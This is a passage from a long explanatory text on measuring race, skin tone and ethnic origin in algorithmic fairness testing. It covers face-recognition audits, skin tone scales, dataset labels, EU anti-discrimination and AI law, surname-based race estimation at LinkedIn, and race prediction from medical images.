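| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The table gives the share of faces each program got wrong. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the collection but at least 61% of every program's errors. Skin tone alone cannot explain this, since Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men.

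Differences in photo quality could have caused the gap in error rates, because the European parliaments tended to publish sharper photographs. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore analyzed South Africa separately, where the photographs were consistent and members' skin tones varied widely. Among the South African members, Microsoft's program misclassified 24% of the darker-skinned women and no one else.

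It is still unclear how much skin type itself contributed to the errors. About 97% of the darker faces came from African parliaments and 87% of the lighter ones from European parliaments, so the two groups also differed in ancestry and probably in facial shape and hairstyle. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledge that the companies' training data may have lacked certain facial shapes or ways of presenting as a woman. Skin type was enough to identify whom the programs failed, but explaining the failures would require more information.

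The companies improved their programs anyway. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) report in *Actionable Auditing* that by August 2018 the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17% at IBM. Amazon's program, which the first test had not covered, had a 31% error rate for the same group.

### The Fitzpatrick and Monk scales

The Fitzpatrick scale was an awkward choice for this purpose. Dermatologists first used it to describe how white skin reacts to sunlight, and added the types for brown and black skin later. Three of its six types can apply to people whom others see as white, which leaves few distinctions for everyone else. A proper assessment also involves a questionnaire, but fairness researchers usually have only a photograph.

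The sociologist Ellis Monk designed a ten-shade alternative, which Google released in 2022. Annotators match a person's skin to one of the shades, so they don't have to guess how easily that person burns. For *Which Skin Tone Measures Are the Most Inclusive?*, Heldreth, Monk and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,214 Americans. Respondents, especially those with darker skin, considered the Monk scale more inclusive than the Fitzpatrick scale. There was no meaningful difference in how well people felt represented by the Monk scale and by a cosmetics company's 40 shades. The survey did not test whether annotators can use the scale accurately.

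Both scales reduce skin colour mainly to a position between light and dark. CIELAB, a standard colour system, uses three numbers to measure lightness, the balance of red and green, and the balance of yellow and blue. Two people can have equally light skin, but one person's may be redder and the other's yellower. If a camera handled one of these hues badly, a test that recorded only lightness could miss the problem.

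Measuring only skin colour leaves out the rest of the face, which is a larger omission. People also judge race by noses, lips, eyes and hair, and these features can change how dark skin appears. In one well-known illusion, people see an average Black face as darker than an average white face, although the two images are equally bright. For the doctoral thesis *Faces in the Machine*, Doh showed the pair to two AI models ten times each. Gemini 2.0 described one face as darker every time, and ChatGPT-4o did so eight times.

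### Measured and perceived skin tone

The illusion raises the question of whether to record skin tone by measuring the colour or by asking people what they see. Rejón (2025), in *Automated transcoloration?*, did both for 3,000 portraits of Mexican legislators. Software measured the colour of each face and matched it to a standard palette. Three to seven volunteers also matched each face to that palette, and Rejón averaged their answers.

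The software and the volunteers gave the same shade for only 5.2% of the portraits. Most disagreements were small, and the volunteers tended to give darker ratings to legislators whom the software also rated as darker. Rejón concludes that software is a reasonable substitute for human coders in Mexico.

That conclusion seems optimistic. Fleiss' kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The article's text gives kappa as 0.934, but that is the agreement before correcting for chance, and kappa is actually 0.25. Another measure that corrects for chance gives 0.73, so the strength of the agreement depends heavily on the statistic.

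As with Roth's dimensions of race, the better measurement depends on who or what might be discriminating. A test of a camera needs the skin colour in the image, while a study of employers needs perceived skin tone, even if a suit or hairstyle influenced that perception. Rejón recommends collecting both measurements when possible.

### Race and skin tone in basketball

Few studies record race and skin tone separately for the same people and compare the results. *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection* does so for 505 players and 69 referees in the WNBA, the American women's basketball league, between 2004 and 2014. In 2007, newspapers reported research showing that referees in the men's league called more fouls on players of another race. The paper examines whether this publicity also changed the behaviour of referees in the women's league.

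The researchers collected one photograph of each person. They recorded race using both the FairFace program and human raters, and used other software to measure skin lightness on a scale from 0 to 100. They then tested whether players received more or fewer fouls when the three referees differed from them on these measures. They compared each player with herself within a season so that aggressive players would not distort the result.

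The researchers found no sign of bias before the publicity. From 2007 to 2010, referees called fewer fouls on players who looked different from them, perhaps because they were afraid of seeming prejudiced. The effect had disappeared by 2011–2014.

| Measure | Change in fouls per 40 minutes, 2007–2010 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Race, according to FairFace | −0.18 | 0.205 |
| Race, according to human raters | −0.26 | 0.046 |
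| Difference in skin lightness | −0.085 | 0.003 |

The first two rows show the estimated change in a Black player's fouls, relative to a non-Black player's, when an all-Black refereeing crew is replaced by one with no Black members. The third shows the estimated effect of increasing the difference in lightness by one standard deviation (about four points). The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if none existed, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

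FairFace's labels matched the human raters' for 94.8% of people. Both sets of labels included 335 Black players, although not exactly the same ones. FairFace labelled 23 referees as Black, and the raters labelled 27. These few differences were enough to change whether the result was statistically significant. The two estimates are well within each other's margin of error, so they do not really conflict, but a researcher who had only FairFace's labels would have reported no significant effect.

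Skin tone gave the clearest result, probably because it preserves differences within each race. Lightness ranged from 21 to 71 among Black players and from 42 to 79 among the others, so some Black players had lighter skin than some non-Black players. The effect was small, about 2% of the average number of fouls. The study also could not identify which referee called each foul.

### What racial labels mean in face datasets

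Many face datasets have racial labels instead of skin tone labels. Annotators usually assign the racial labels by looking at the photographs, so these labels also record appearance, but less explicitly. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, examined four datasets with categories for Black, white, Asian and South Asian people to see whether the categories meant the same thing in each.

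They could not ask the original annotators, so they trained software to imitate them:

1. Train one classifier on 80% of the faces in each dataset, so that it learns to assign races as that dataset's annotators did.
2. Give all four classifiers the same new faces.
3. Measure how often they assign the same race, using Fleiss' kappa.

Each classifier matched the annotators' labels for 81–93% of the held-out faces from its own dataset, but averaged 72–81% on the other three datasets.

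The annotators might have followed different rules, or the datasets might have contained different kinds of faces. To find out, Khan and Fu split each dataset into three parts and trained a classifier on each part. For three of the four datasets, the three classifiers agreed with one another more than the original four did, even though each was trained on a third as much data. This suggests that the annotators of different datasets did follow different rules.

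The classifiers agreed most about Black faces (0.78) and least about white ones (0.62). Khan and Fu suspected that the datasets contained only a narrow range of Black people. They collected photographs of people from eight ethnic groups, two from distant parts of each region that the racial categories were supposed to cover.

| Category expected from geography | More consistent group | Less consistent group |
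|---|---|---|
| Black | Gambian (0.89) | Ethiopian (0.58) |
| White | Icelandic (0.94) | Sardinian (0.49) |
| Asian | Korean (0.96) | Filipino (0.47) |
| South Asian | Bengali (0.70) | Balochi (0.35) |

In every region, the classifiers agreed much more about one group than the other. Khan and Fu interpret this as evidence of stereotypes in the datasets. For example, the classifiers were most likely to agree that a person was white if the person was blond. Most African Americans have ancestors from West or Central Africa, so a dataset with many American photographs might contain few people who look Ethiopian. Each group had only 27 to 49 photographs, so the individual figures are imprecise, but the gaps are large.

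A company could test its software on equal numbers of Black, white, Asian and South Asian faces and still not notice that it works badly for many people. If the software worked well on Gambians but badly on Ethiopians, it would score well for Black people on a dataset with few Ethiopian faces. The company might also fix a problem on one dataset and find that the problem persisted on another, because "Asian" covered different faces in each.

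The labels are also an unreliable guide to descent. People from north-east India belong in the South Asian category by geography, but some have features that many observers associate with East Asia. An annotator has to choose between origin and appearance, and someone who later uses the dataset may not know which the annotator chose.

### A proposal to replace race with local traits

In *Position*, Doh, Höltgen and colleagues (2025) propose that machine learning researchers replace fixed racial categories, wherever possible, with measurements of the traits that lead to discrimination in a particular place, such as skin tone, facial features, spoken language and nationality. Researchers would choose the traits together with local experts and the communities affected.

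One reason for this view is that American racial categories do not suit other countries. In Europe, Roma people often face discrimination, and there is some prejudice between northern and southern Europeans. A test with a single "white" category could miss both. In the thesis, Doh describes a review of 78 papers with titles that referred to fairness or bias, drawn from two leading machine learning and computer vision conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 29 used race to test fairness between groups, and all 29 took their categories from existing datasets.

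Another reason is that single labels misrepresent mixed-race people. Giving every combination its own label would be impractical, because seven basic categories would produce 127 labels.

For photographs, the proposal would mean recording several features separately. Doh cites researchers who added labels for skin tone, eyelids, noses, lips and hair to two public face datasets. They found that face recognition worked less well for people with darker skin, wider noses or eyelids without a crease, and even less well for people with combinations of these traits.

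For spreadsheet data, Doh suggests a different method, adapted from the economist Rose. A formula takes characteristics such as a person's name, language and birthplace and estimates how others would perceive that person's race. For example, it might estimate that 70% of employers would see an applicant as Black and 20% would see her as Hispanic. Researchers could then check whether a hiring program's errors vary with those percentages, without assigning her to either group. The method is difficult to apply because somebody still has to produce the percentages.

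Involving communities is meant to keep researchers from inventing new categories for other people. Doh wants communities to take part from the moment researchers define the problem, and to have real power over decisions. Researchers should also publish how they involved people and adapt their methods to each region. Without these measures, consultation can become a formality.

Some people would object that racial categories help groups organise and prove discrimination. When the US government considered letting people choose more than one race, some civil rights groups opposed it for this reason. Doh accepts that racial categories are sometimes necessary, but wants researchers to justify using them in each case. Researchers may also have no other data to use. The race column in the COMPAS data, for example, does not record how dark anyone's skin was.

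Measuring more traits also requires far more data. Six skin types and only two options each for eyelids, nose, lips, hair colour and hair texture make 192 combinations. The 1,270 politicians in *Gender Shades* would provide an average of fewer than seven people per combination, too few to estimate an error rate reliably. A researcher could study one or two traits at a time, but would then need to know in advance which combinations matter.

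Listing noses, lips and eyelids also risks reviving the idea of races as bodily types. Doh criticises researchers who present such features as substitutes for race, and prefers to treat them as part of how discrimination works. Annotators could still easily start treating the features as substitutes for race. The proposal is promising for faces, but few fairness tests have used this kind of labelling, so there is little evidence of how well it works.

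### From appearance to character

People have long claimed to read character from faces. In the nineteenth century the Italian criminologist Cesare Lombroso argued that criminals had primitive physical features. Doh describes modern versions of this idea, including a 2016 study that claimed to identify criminals from photographs. Its program mostly detected facial expressions, so in effect it classified people who looked less cheerful as criminals. A company called Faception has marketed software that supposedly recognises terrorists and paedophiles.

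Recording skin tone for a fairness test does not imply that appearance is linked to behaviour. The danger is that someone else may use the labels to look for such a link. For instance, if police stop dark-skinned people more often, a program trained on arrest photographs could learn to associate dark skin with crime. Its designers might then mistake this effect of policing for evidence that appearance predicts criminality.

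Image generators can also depict a broad category with a narrow range of appearances. When Doh asked two of them for pictures of "a mixed-race person", they mostly produced people with medium-brown skin and curly hair. The generated faces were more alike than those in a set of photographs of people who had described themselves as multiracial. If researchers used such images to fill gaps in a test set, they would add more faces of a type that annotators already recognise and still leave out many others.

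### Picking out a minority

A classifier that labels the race of people in a dataset can just as easily label people walking past a camera. The clearest evidence of this comes from China, where the authorities have detained large numbers of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The New York Times reported in April 2019 that police in Sanmenxia had used face recognition 500,000 times in one month to check whether residents were Uyghurs. Procurement documents showed that almost two dozen police departments across China had sought similar technology since 2018.

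In December 2020, The Washington Post and IPVM, an organisation that researches video surveillance, revealed a Huawei test report from 2018. According to the report, Megvii's face recognition software had passed a test of a "Uyghur alarm" on Huawei's equipment. Huawei said this was only a test and nobody had used the system in the real world. Megvii said it did not design its products to target ethnic groups. Megvii also makes Face++, one of the three programs tested in *Gender Shades*.

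There is no sign that these systems came from fairness research, and police forces with large photograph databases hardly need academic datasets. But public tools make such systems easier to build for anyone with fewer resources. Khan and Fu note that advertisers were already using software that estimates race, which could let a company show different offers to different racial groups without asking anyone's race.

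The risk probably depends on what the software records. A program that measures only skin lightness would be poor at identifying Uyghurs, because their skin tones overlap with those of the Han majority, but one that records eyelids, noses and hair could be much better. So the detailed measurements that make an audit more informative may also make its tools more dangerous.

### The EU ban on inferring race from biometric data

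The European Union's AI Act bans some of these uses. Article 5 prohibits systems that categorise individual people from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and since August 2025 companies that break it have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

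A shop in Paris could not use a camera to guess each customer's race and choose advertisements accordingly. The ban concerns what a system infers, so a program that only measured skin tone to adjust a camera's exposure would probably be legal. The ban would still apply if a company called its categories "skin types" but used them to infer race.

The Act makes an exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets. This matters for fairness research because a developer may need to check whether a set of training photographs contains enough dark-skinned people. Running a race classifier over a stored dataset to check its balance should normally fall within the exception. It is much harder to defend running one on every customer of a live service, even if the company only wants to monitor its error rates.

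The same clause exempts law enforcement when it categorises biometric data. The Act's introductory text gives the mild example of sorting images by hair or eye colour, but the wording is unclear about what else police may do. This is a serious weakness, because the best-documented abuse of the technology is by police.

The exception for datasets does not override the EU's separate rules on collecting ethnic data, and it applies only if the images were lawful to begin with. That condition can be hard to meet. IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset had unusually detailed facial measurements and was intended to make face recognition fairer. According to Doh, IBM discontinued it after it emerged that the photographs came from the internet without the explicit consent of the people in them.

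## The view that tests should use ethnic origin

Some discrimination has little to do with appearance. A Dalit, a member of a group that other Indians once called "untouchable", may have the same skin tone as a high-caste neighbour, and many Roma look like other Europeans. Supporters of the ethnic-origin conception want fairness tests to record descent because officials, employers and landlords in these societies discriminate by it.

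Supporters of this view also object that broad racial labels combine peoples with very different histories. In the United States, "Black" covers both descendants of people enslaved there and recent immigrants from Nigeria. An average for everyone under that label can hide a problem that affects only one of these groups.

### Caste in India

Caste fits the ethnic-origin conception because people inherit it from their parents, and it fits the social-status conception because castes are ranked. Dalits and other groups that the government lists as Scheduled Castes made up about a sixth of India's population in the 2011 census.

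Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 36 experts on India for *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*. They concluded that standard fairness methods rely on Western assumptions, including that each record describes one person. In India several members of a family may share a phone, so a lender that scores people by their phone use could score a husband and wife as one person. Replacing "race" with "caste" in the usual equations would not correct this error.

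Researchers can test language models for caste bias without knowing anyone's caste. In *Indian-BhED* (2024), Khandelwal, Tonneau and colleagues gave models pairs of sentences, one with a stereotype and one without. GPT-3.5 and two sizes of GPT-2 preferred the caste stereotype in 63–79% of cases. MIT Technology Review repeated part of the test in 2025 with GPT-5, which chose the stereotype in 80 of 105 sentences. OpenAI has since replaced all of these models.

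A test of a lending program is harder, because someone has to find out each applicant's caste. Many Indian surnames indicate caste, but some families have dropped or changed theirs to escape discrimination. A test that relied on surnames would miss many of those families.

### "Racial or ethnic origin" in European law

The European Union's Race Equality Directive of 2000 forbids discrimination based on "racial or ethnic origin" in areas such as work, education and housing. In the preamble, the EU rejects theories of separate human races, so the term "racial origin" does not imply a biological conception of race. The directive defines neither term, and courts have had to decide what "ethnic origin" means.

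An important early case, *CHEZ* (2015), concerned electricity meters in the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa. The power company hung meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, too high for residents to read, and below two metres elsewhere. The EU's Court of Justice described ethnic groups as having things in common such as nationality, religion, language, culture and background. It also held that a shopkeeper in the district could complain of discrimination even though she was not Roma. A fairness test that sorted customers by their own origin would have grouped her with the non-Roma customers whom the practice did not affect.

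The court took a narrower approach in *Jyske Finans* (2017). A Danish car-loan company asked for extra identification from customers whose driving licences showed a birthplace outside the EU and four closely linked countries, including Norway and Switzerland. One customer, a Danish citizen born in Bosnia, complained. According to a summary by ERA, a legal training academy, the court reasoned that country of birth cannot establish ethnic origin by itself because a country can contain several ethnic groups. A bank's identity-checking software could apply the same rule as the loan company to thousands of people a day.

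### The Danish housing case

The fullest recent discussion of ethnic origin comes from a dispute over public housing in Denmark. Danish law requires some neighbourhoods to reduce their share of public family housing, which can mean evicting tenants. Neighbourhoods qualify partly on four social criteria. One of these, according to Rosenberg Khawaja in *Discrimination on grounds of racial or ethnic origin*, is that more than 40% of working-age residents are neither employed nor studying. A neighbourhood that meets two of the criteria faces compulsory redevelopment only if "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" have also made up more than half of its residents for five years.

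According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), the law defines an immigrant as someone born abroad with no parent who was both born in Denmark and a Danish citizen. A descendant is someone born in Denmark who has no such parent, or whose parents both kept a foreign nationality. Western countries are the EU states, a few other European countries, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

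Applying those rules to four hypothetical residents shows how far the Danish category differs from both citizenship and race.

| Resident | Danish category | Citizenship |
|---|---|---|
| Woman born in Copenhagen to parents born in Lebanon | Non-Western descendant | Danish |
| Roma man born in Romania | Western immigrant | Romanian |
| Black woman born in Chicago to American parents | Western immigrant | American |
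| Man born in Aarhus to Danish citizens born in Denmark, with Turkish grandparents | Danish origin | Danish |

A fairness test based on this category could not detect discrimination against Roma from EU countries or against Black Americans. But citizenship would be a poor replacement. *Race Discrimination and Access to Public Housing* reports that the vast majority of people affected in the cases before the court were Danish citizens.

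In December 2025 the court held that nationality or country of birth alone could not establish ethnic origin, but that a combination of factors could. The Danish category combined a person's birthplace, the parents' birthplaces and nationalities, and a judgement about which countries are Western. The court added that a category can refer to ethnic origin even if it covers many ethnic groups, so the tenants did not have to show that they all belonged to the same group.

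The ruling left the Danish courts to decide whether the law discriminates. FRA's *CJEU Case C-417/23 / Judgment* (2025) records that the law discriminates directly if it was adopted based on the ethnic origin of most residents in the affected areas and treats everyone there worse than people in comparable areas. If the law is worded neutrally, it discriminates indirectly when it puts certain ethnic groups at a particular disadvantage without a proportionate justification.

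de Vries and Ganty (2026), in *Race, Housing, and the Limits of EU Anti-Discrimination Law*, thought the ruling left very little room for a Danish court to find no direct discrimination. On 23 November 2026, however, Denmark's Supreme Court did so in a case about a different estate, as reported in B.T.'s *Højesteret* (2026). It held that evictions from Nøjsomhed-Sydvej in Helsingør in 2022 were not ethnic discrimination, according to CBS News' *Top Denmark court upholds law allowing eviction of "non-Western" residents from "ghettos"* (2026).

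de Vries and Ganty also criticise the requirement for several factors, because discrimination often depends on a single one. An employer may reject an applicant because of a surname and know nothing of her religion, language or birthplace. This is a good reason for researchers not to copy the legal definition. They can measure the effect of the surname and leave a court to decide whether the resulting disparity counts as ethnic discrimination.

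### Why many European states do not record race

The main historical reason is the Holocaust. Dutch population registers recorded religion, which helped the German occupiers find Jews, and about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands were killed. France also has a constitutional reason. Its Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that diversity studies could not classify people by ethnic origin or race, because the constitution guarantees equality before the law regardless of origin or race.

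Many countries therefore record where people and their parents were born, or which citizenship they hold. These facts are easier to check than a person's race, but after a generation or two they no longer show where a family came from. The grandson of Turkish immigrants in the table above has Danish origin in the official statistics, though an employer may still reject him because of his name.

Birthplace does not identify the Roma, who have lived in Europe for centuries. Some countries ask about ethnicity in the census, but many Roma do not tell officials that they are Roma. Romania's 2021 census counted about 570,000 Roma, compared with a Council of Europe estimate of about 1.85 million. If both figures are roughly right, a test that used census answers would put about two-thirds of the country's Roma in the wrong group.

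### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a computer model to assign risk scores to childcare benefit applications, and officials checked those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), one of the model's inputs was a yes-or-no record of whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Non-citizens received higher risk scores.

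Officials often treated small mistakes on a form as fraud and demanded that families repay all the money they had received. This affected tens of thousands of parents, some of whom lost their homes. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Later that year, the country's data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for using nationality data in an unlawful and discriminatory way.

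It is hard to say how much of the harm came from the citizenship variable. The model only selected applications for checking, while policy and officials' decisions led to the ruinous repayments. Without the variable, officials would still have ruined families, though probably not all the same ones.

The variable also doesn't identify Dutch citizens of foreign descent. The model counted a Dutch citizen of Moroccan descent as Dutch, but the tax authority held records of second nationalities for about 1.4 million Dutch people, and its fraud investigators sometimes searched for applicants by nationality. A fairness test that compared citizens with non-citizens would have detected the model's use of citizenship but could easily have missed the treatment of citizens with foreign parents.

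In 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined the scandal using data on where people and their parents came from. It found that the tax authority had selected parents of foreign origin for checks more often than other parents. Neither the citizenship variable nor a measurement of skin tone could have replaced those data, which is a strong argument for recording origin.

### Inferring origin from names and addresses

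Most companies do not know their customers' ethnic origins. They could ask, but many people would not answer, and those who did might not be representative. Companies can instead use a proxy, such as birthplace, language, neighbourhood or name. Names are the most widely available proxy, and programs can guess a person's likely country or ethnic group of origin by comparing their name with lists of names of known origin.

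The best-known method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which came from research on inequality in health care. It estimates the probability that a person belongs to each of six groups from the person's surname and address. The groups are white, Black, Hispanic, Asian or Pacific Islander, Native American and multiracial. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, give the formula as:

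P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

Here r is a racial or ethnic group, s is the surname and g is the area where the person lives. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the group's national population that lives in the area. The sum over all six groups, written r′, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The numbers come from US census tables.

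Suppose 50% of people with a certain surname are white, 45% are Black and 5% are Hispanic. A woman with this surname lives in an area that is home to 1 in every 100,000 white Americans, 8 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 2 in every 100,000 Hispanic Americans.

| Group | Surname share | People per 100,000 living in the area | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 12% |
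| Black | 0.45 | 8 | 3.60 | 86% |
| Hispanic | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 | 2% |

Her surname alone makes her slightly more likely to be white than Black, but adding her address makes her very likely to be Black. If she moved to an area with figures of 4, 1 and 1, the formula would give an 80% chance that she was white and an 18% chance that she was Black, even though her ancestors would be the same.

### Errors in the estimates

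BISG assumes that once a person's group is known, their surname provides no further information about where they live. This can fail for Filipino Americans, because many have Spanish surnames and many live near other Filipinos. An Asian American named Garcia is therefore much more likely than other Asian Americans to live in a Filipino neighbourhood. The formula uses the average for all Asian Americans, so it tends to overstate the chance that a Garcia in such a neighbourhood is Hispanic.

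Surnames can mislead in other ways. A woman who takes her husband's name may be assigned to his group. Black and white Americans share many surnames, partly because of slavery, so the method depends heavily on address to tell them apart. Its estimates are therefore least certain for Black people in mostly white areas and white people in mostly Black ones.

Researchers can reduce one kind of error by using the probabilities directly instead of assigning everyone to the likeliest group. Take the woman in the first area, whom a program wrongly rejects, and a man with the same surname in the second area, whom it treats correctly. The woman counts as 0.86 of a Black person and the man as 0.18. The estimated error rate for Black people is therefore:

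(0.86 × 1 + 0.18 × 0) ÷ (0.86 + 0.18) = 83%

The same calculation gives 13% for white people. If the woman is Black and the man white, the true rates are 100% and 0%, so the method reduces a gap of 100 points to 70. The gap also shrinks in large samples when many people have uncertain estimates. Assigning each person to a single group can instead exaggerate disparities. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) set out to explain in *Fairness Under Unawareness* why it had often done so.

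More basically, BISG does not estimate ethnic origin. If Marisol, the hypothetical Dominican immigrant, had the surname Rodríguez, the formula would almost certainly classify her as Hispanic. It would not distinguish her from a Mexican or Cuban American, or reflect that strangers see her as Black. It also has no category for caste, Roma descent or any individual Asian ethnic group.

### Measuring fairness at LinkedIn

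In a June 2026 paper, Osoba and colleagues describe how LinkedIn uses BISG to test the systems that rank people and recommendations on its site. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have told it their race or ethnicity. The company did not want to store guesses about the rest, so its engineers built a system that calculates the probabilities, uses them once and deletes them.

Two teams take part. One has the racial probabilities, and the other has the results of the program under test.

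1. Each team encrypts its data. The first team also changes about 5% of members' own answers at random, so nobody can be sure that a particular answer is genuine.
2. The teams match their records using member numbers that both have encrypted, and then delete the numbers.
3. The first team multiplies the encrypted results by the racial probabilities and adds them up for each group. The encryption allows this arithmetic without revealing the results.
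4. The second team decrypts only the group totals and calculates the averages.

Neither team sees a member's identity, racial probabilities and test result together. In a trial on synthetic data with known answers, the encrypted calculation was accurate to within 0.0003.

The company reports tests of two real systems. In the first, which ranks members, it looked for signs that people from historically marginalised groups were ranked too low or too high. It found no significant bias in the top six positions. In the second, which recommends items to members, it found no significant difference in the quality of recommendations among the six groups.

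These results rule out large gaps better than small ones. Uncertain estimates of race tend to make a real gap look smaller, and LinkedIn's margins of error do not account for BISG errors. The company also reports a disparity only when the groups' margins of error do not overlap, which is stricter than the usual statistical test.

The first test would satisfy few supporters of the ethnic-origin view. It needed many examples of members from different groups ranked next to each other, so LinkedIn combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group. The combined average would probably have hidden a problem that affected only Navajo or only Dominican members.

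Osoba and colleagues doubt that their method would transfer easily to Europe. The United States has standard categories and detailed census tables, but in the EU, migration, religion, Roma descent and African descent matter to different degrees in different countries, and governments collect inconsistent data on them. A company could use the same encryption there, but it would first have to decide which groups to compare and find reliable information about their names and addresses.

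### Risks of recording descent

More specific groups are also smaller. If a program makes mistakes about 6 of 30 Roma applicants, its measured error rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 34%. A researcher could combine the Roma with other minorities to get a more precise figure, but would lose the detail that justified recording origin.

Members of small groups are also easier to identify. A table of error rates by town and origin might include a town with only one Hmong family, and anyone who knew the family could read its result there. Someone could also subtract one published total from another to find the figures for people counted in only one of them. LinkedIn sets a minimum group size for its tests partly to prevent this.

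The gravest danger is persecution, which has continued since the Second World War, including in democracies. In 2013 the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* revealed that police in southern Sweden had a register of more than 4,000 Roma, many of them children. The register traced family relationships, so people could be included because of their relatives rather than anything they had done. A company's fairness data would be less dangerous if it held only temporary probabilities of each customer's ethnic origin, but a permanent list of customers by descent could be used in the same way as the police register.

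People may also mistake descent for genetics. In 2009 the UK Border Agency began a pilot that used DNA tests, among other methods, to check whether asylum seekers came from Somalia. Geneticists objected that DNA does not follow national borders, and the agency abandoned the idea. Ethnic origin depends on language, religion, family history and how other people define the group, as the Court of Justice recognised. The genetic ancestry of a child adopted from Korea by a Danish family, for example, does not show which language or religion she grew up with. Researchers who record origin should therefore say whether they mean birthplace, family history or membership of a people.

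### EU rules on sensitive data since July 2026

EU data protection law treats racial or ethnic origin as a special category of personal data, which companies may not process unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that data can belong to a special category even if they reveal the sensitive fact only indirectly, so estimating Europeans' ethnic origin from their names would probably not avoid the rules. Nationality, the variable in the Dutch scandal, is not a special category, so a European company can collect it more easily than the data on ethnic origin it would need to check for ethnic discrimination.

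The EU's AI Act of 2024 created an exception for finding and correcting bias. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) analyses the original version, Article 10(5), which applied only to providers of high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring. Providers are the organisations that develop these systems or put them on the market under their own name.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision with a broader one, Article 4a. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the change took effect on 27 July 2026. The exception now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as providers and users of other AI systems. A city that buys a program to assess permit applications could use data on ethnic origin to test it, even if the program does not count as high-risk.

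The processing must be strictly necessary, and an organisation has to meet all of these conditions:

- No other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do the job.
- Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and strong security protects them, including replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
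- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

These safeguards deal with several of the dangers of recording descent, but some make testing harder. The ban on access by other parties could prevent a company from giving the data to an outside auditor, although an independent audit is usually more convincing than a company's own. Deleting the data protects people from later misuse, but also prevents anyone from rechecking the original result. LinkedIn's approach of recalculating estimates for each test might avoid this problem.

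The wider exception is voluntary and does not require organisations to test for bias. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to examine their data for bias, but the same 2026 reform postponed the deadlines for the high-risk rules. A separate proposal to change EU data protection law was still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

Even with permission to use data on ethnic origin, a French bank that wanted to test its lending program would have to ask its customers about their origins or infer them. It would also have to choose the categories itself, because France has no official list of ethnic groups.

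## What it shows that models can predict race from medical images

According to *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*, radiologists do no better than chance at telling a patient's race from a chest x-ray. Software can do it almost perfectly. This seems to support the biological conception of race, because an x-ray shows the inside of the body and not a person's name, accent or skin colour.

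The best-known evidence comes from Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. They trained models on images labelled with patients' self-reported race. They compared only Asian, Black and white patients, because there were too few Native Americans and the datasets recorded Hispanic patients inconsistently.

They measured accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC). For Black patients, the AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher "Black" score to a randomly chosen Black patient than to a randomly chosen patient of another race. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

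| Image | Patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Chest x-ray (three datasets) | about 209,000 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Chest CT scan | 512 | 0.96 |
| Neck x-ray | 997 | 0.92 |
| Hand x-ray | 691 | 0.91 |
| Mammogram | 27,160 | 0.81 |

The chest x-ray models also worked on patients from hospitals that had supplied none of their training data, with AUCs of 0.91–0.98.

### The explanations that Gichoya and colleagues tested

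If Black patients in the data were heavier on average, a model might predict race by detecting weight. To check explanations like this, Gichoya and colleagues tried to predict race from other facts about the patients, without images. They also tested the image models on healthier patients and on altered images.

| Information available | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.57–0.61 |
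| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Chest x-rays that showed no disease | 0.94 |
| Chest x-rays with the brightest areas, such as bone, flattened to one shade | 0.94–0.96 |

The models could still predict race from badly damaged images. They usually did almost as well with one-ninth of an x-ray as with the whole. They also did well on images filtered so heavily that the team's radiologists could not recognise them as x-rays. Using images from a single hospital or type of machine made little difference.

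None of these factors can be the whole explanation, but each could be part of it. Illness could reveal more about race in an x-ray than in the records, because a list of diagnoses may include heart disease but the x-ray also shows how enlarged the heart is. When the researchers trained a model on data with an equal distribution of diseases, its AUC was only 0.75, though it may also have had fewer images to learn from. They also acknowledge that some bone may have remained visible after they flattened the bright areas. This is a real gap in the evidence, because earlier studies had found that Black Americans have denser bones on average.

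### Why accurate prediction does not make race a biological kind

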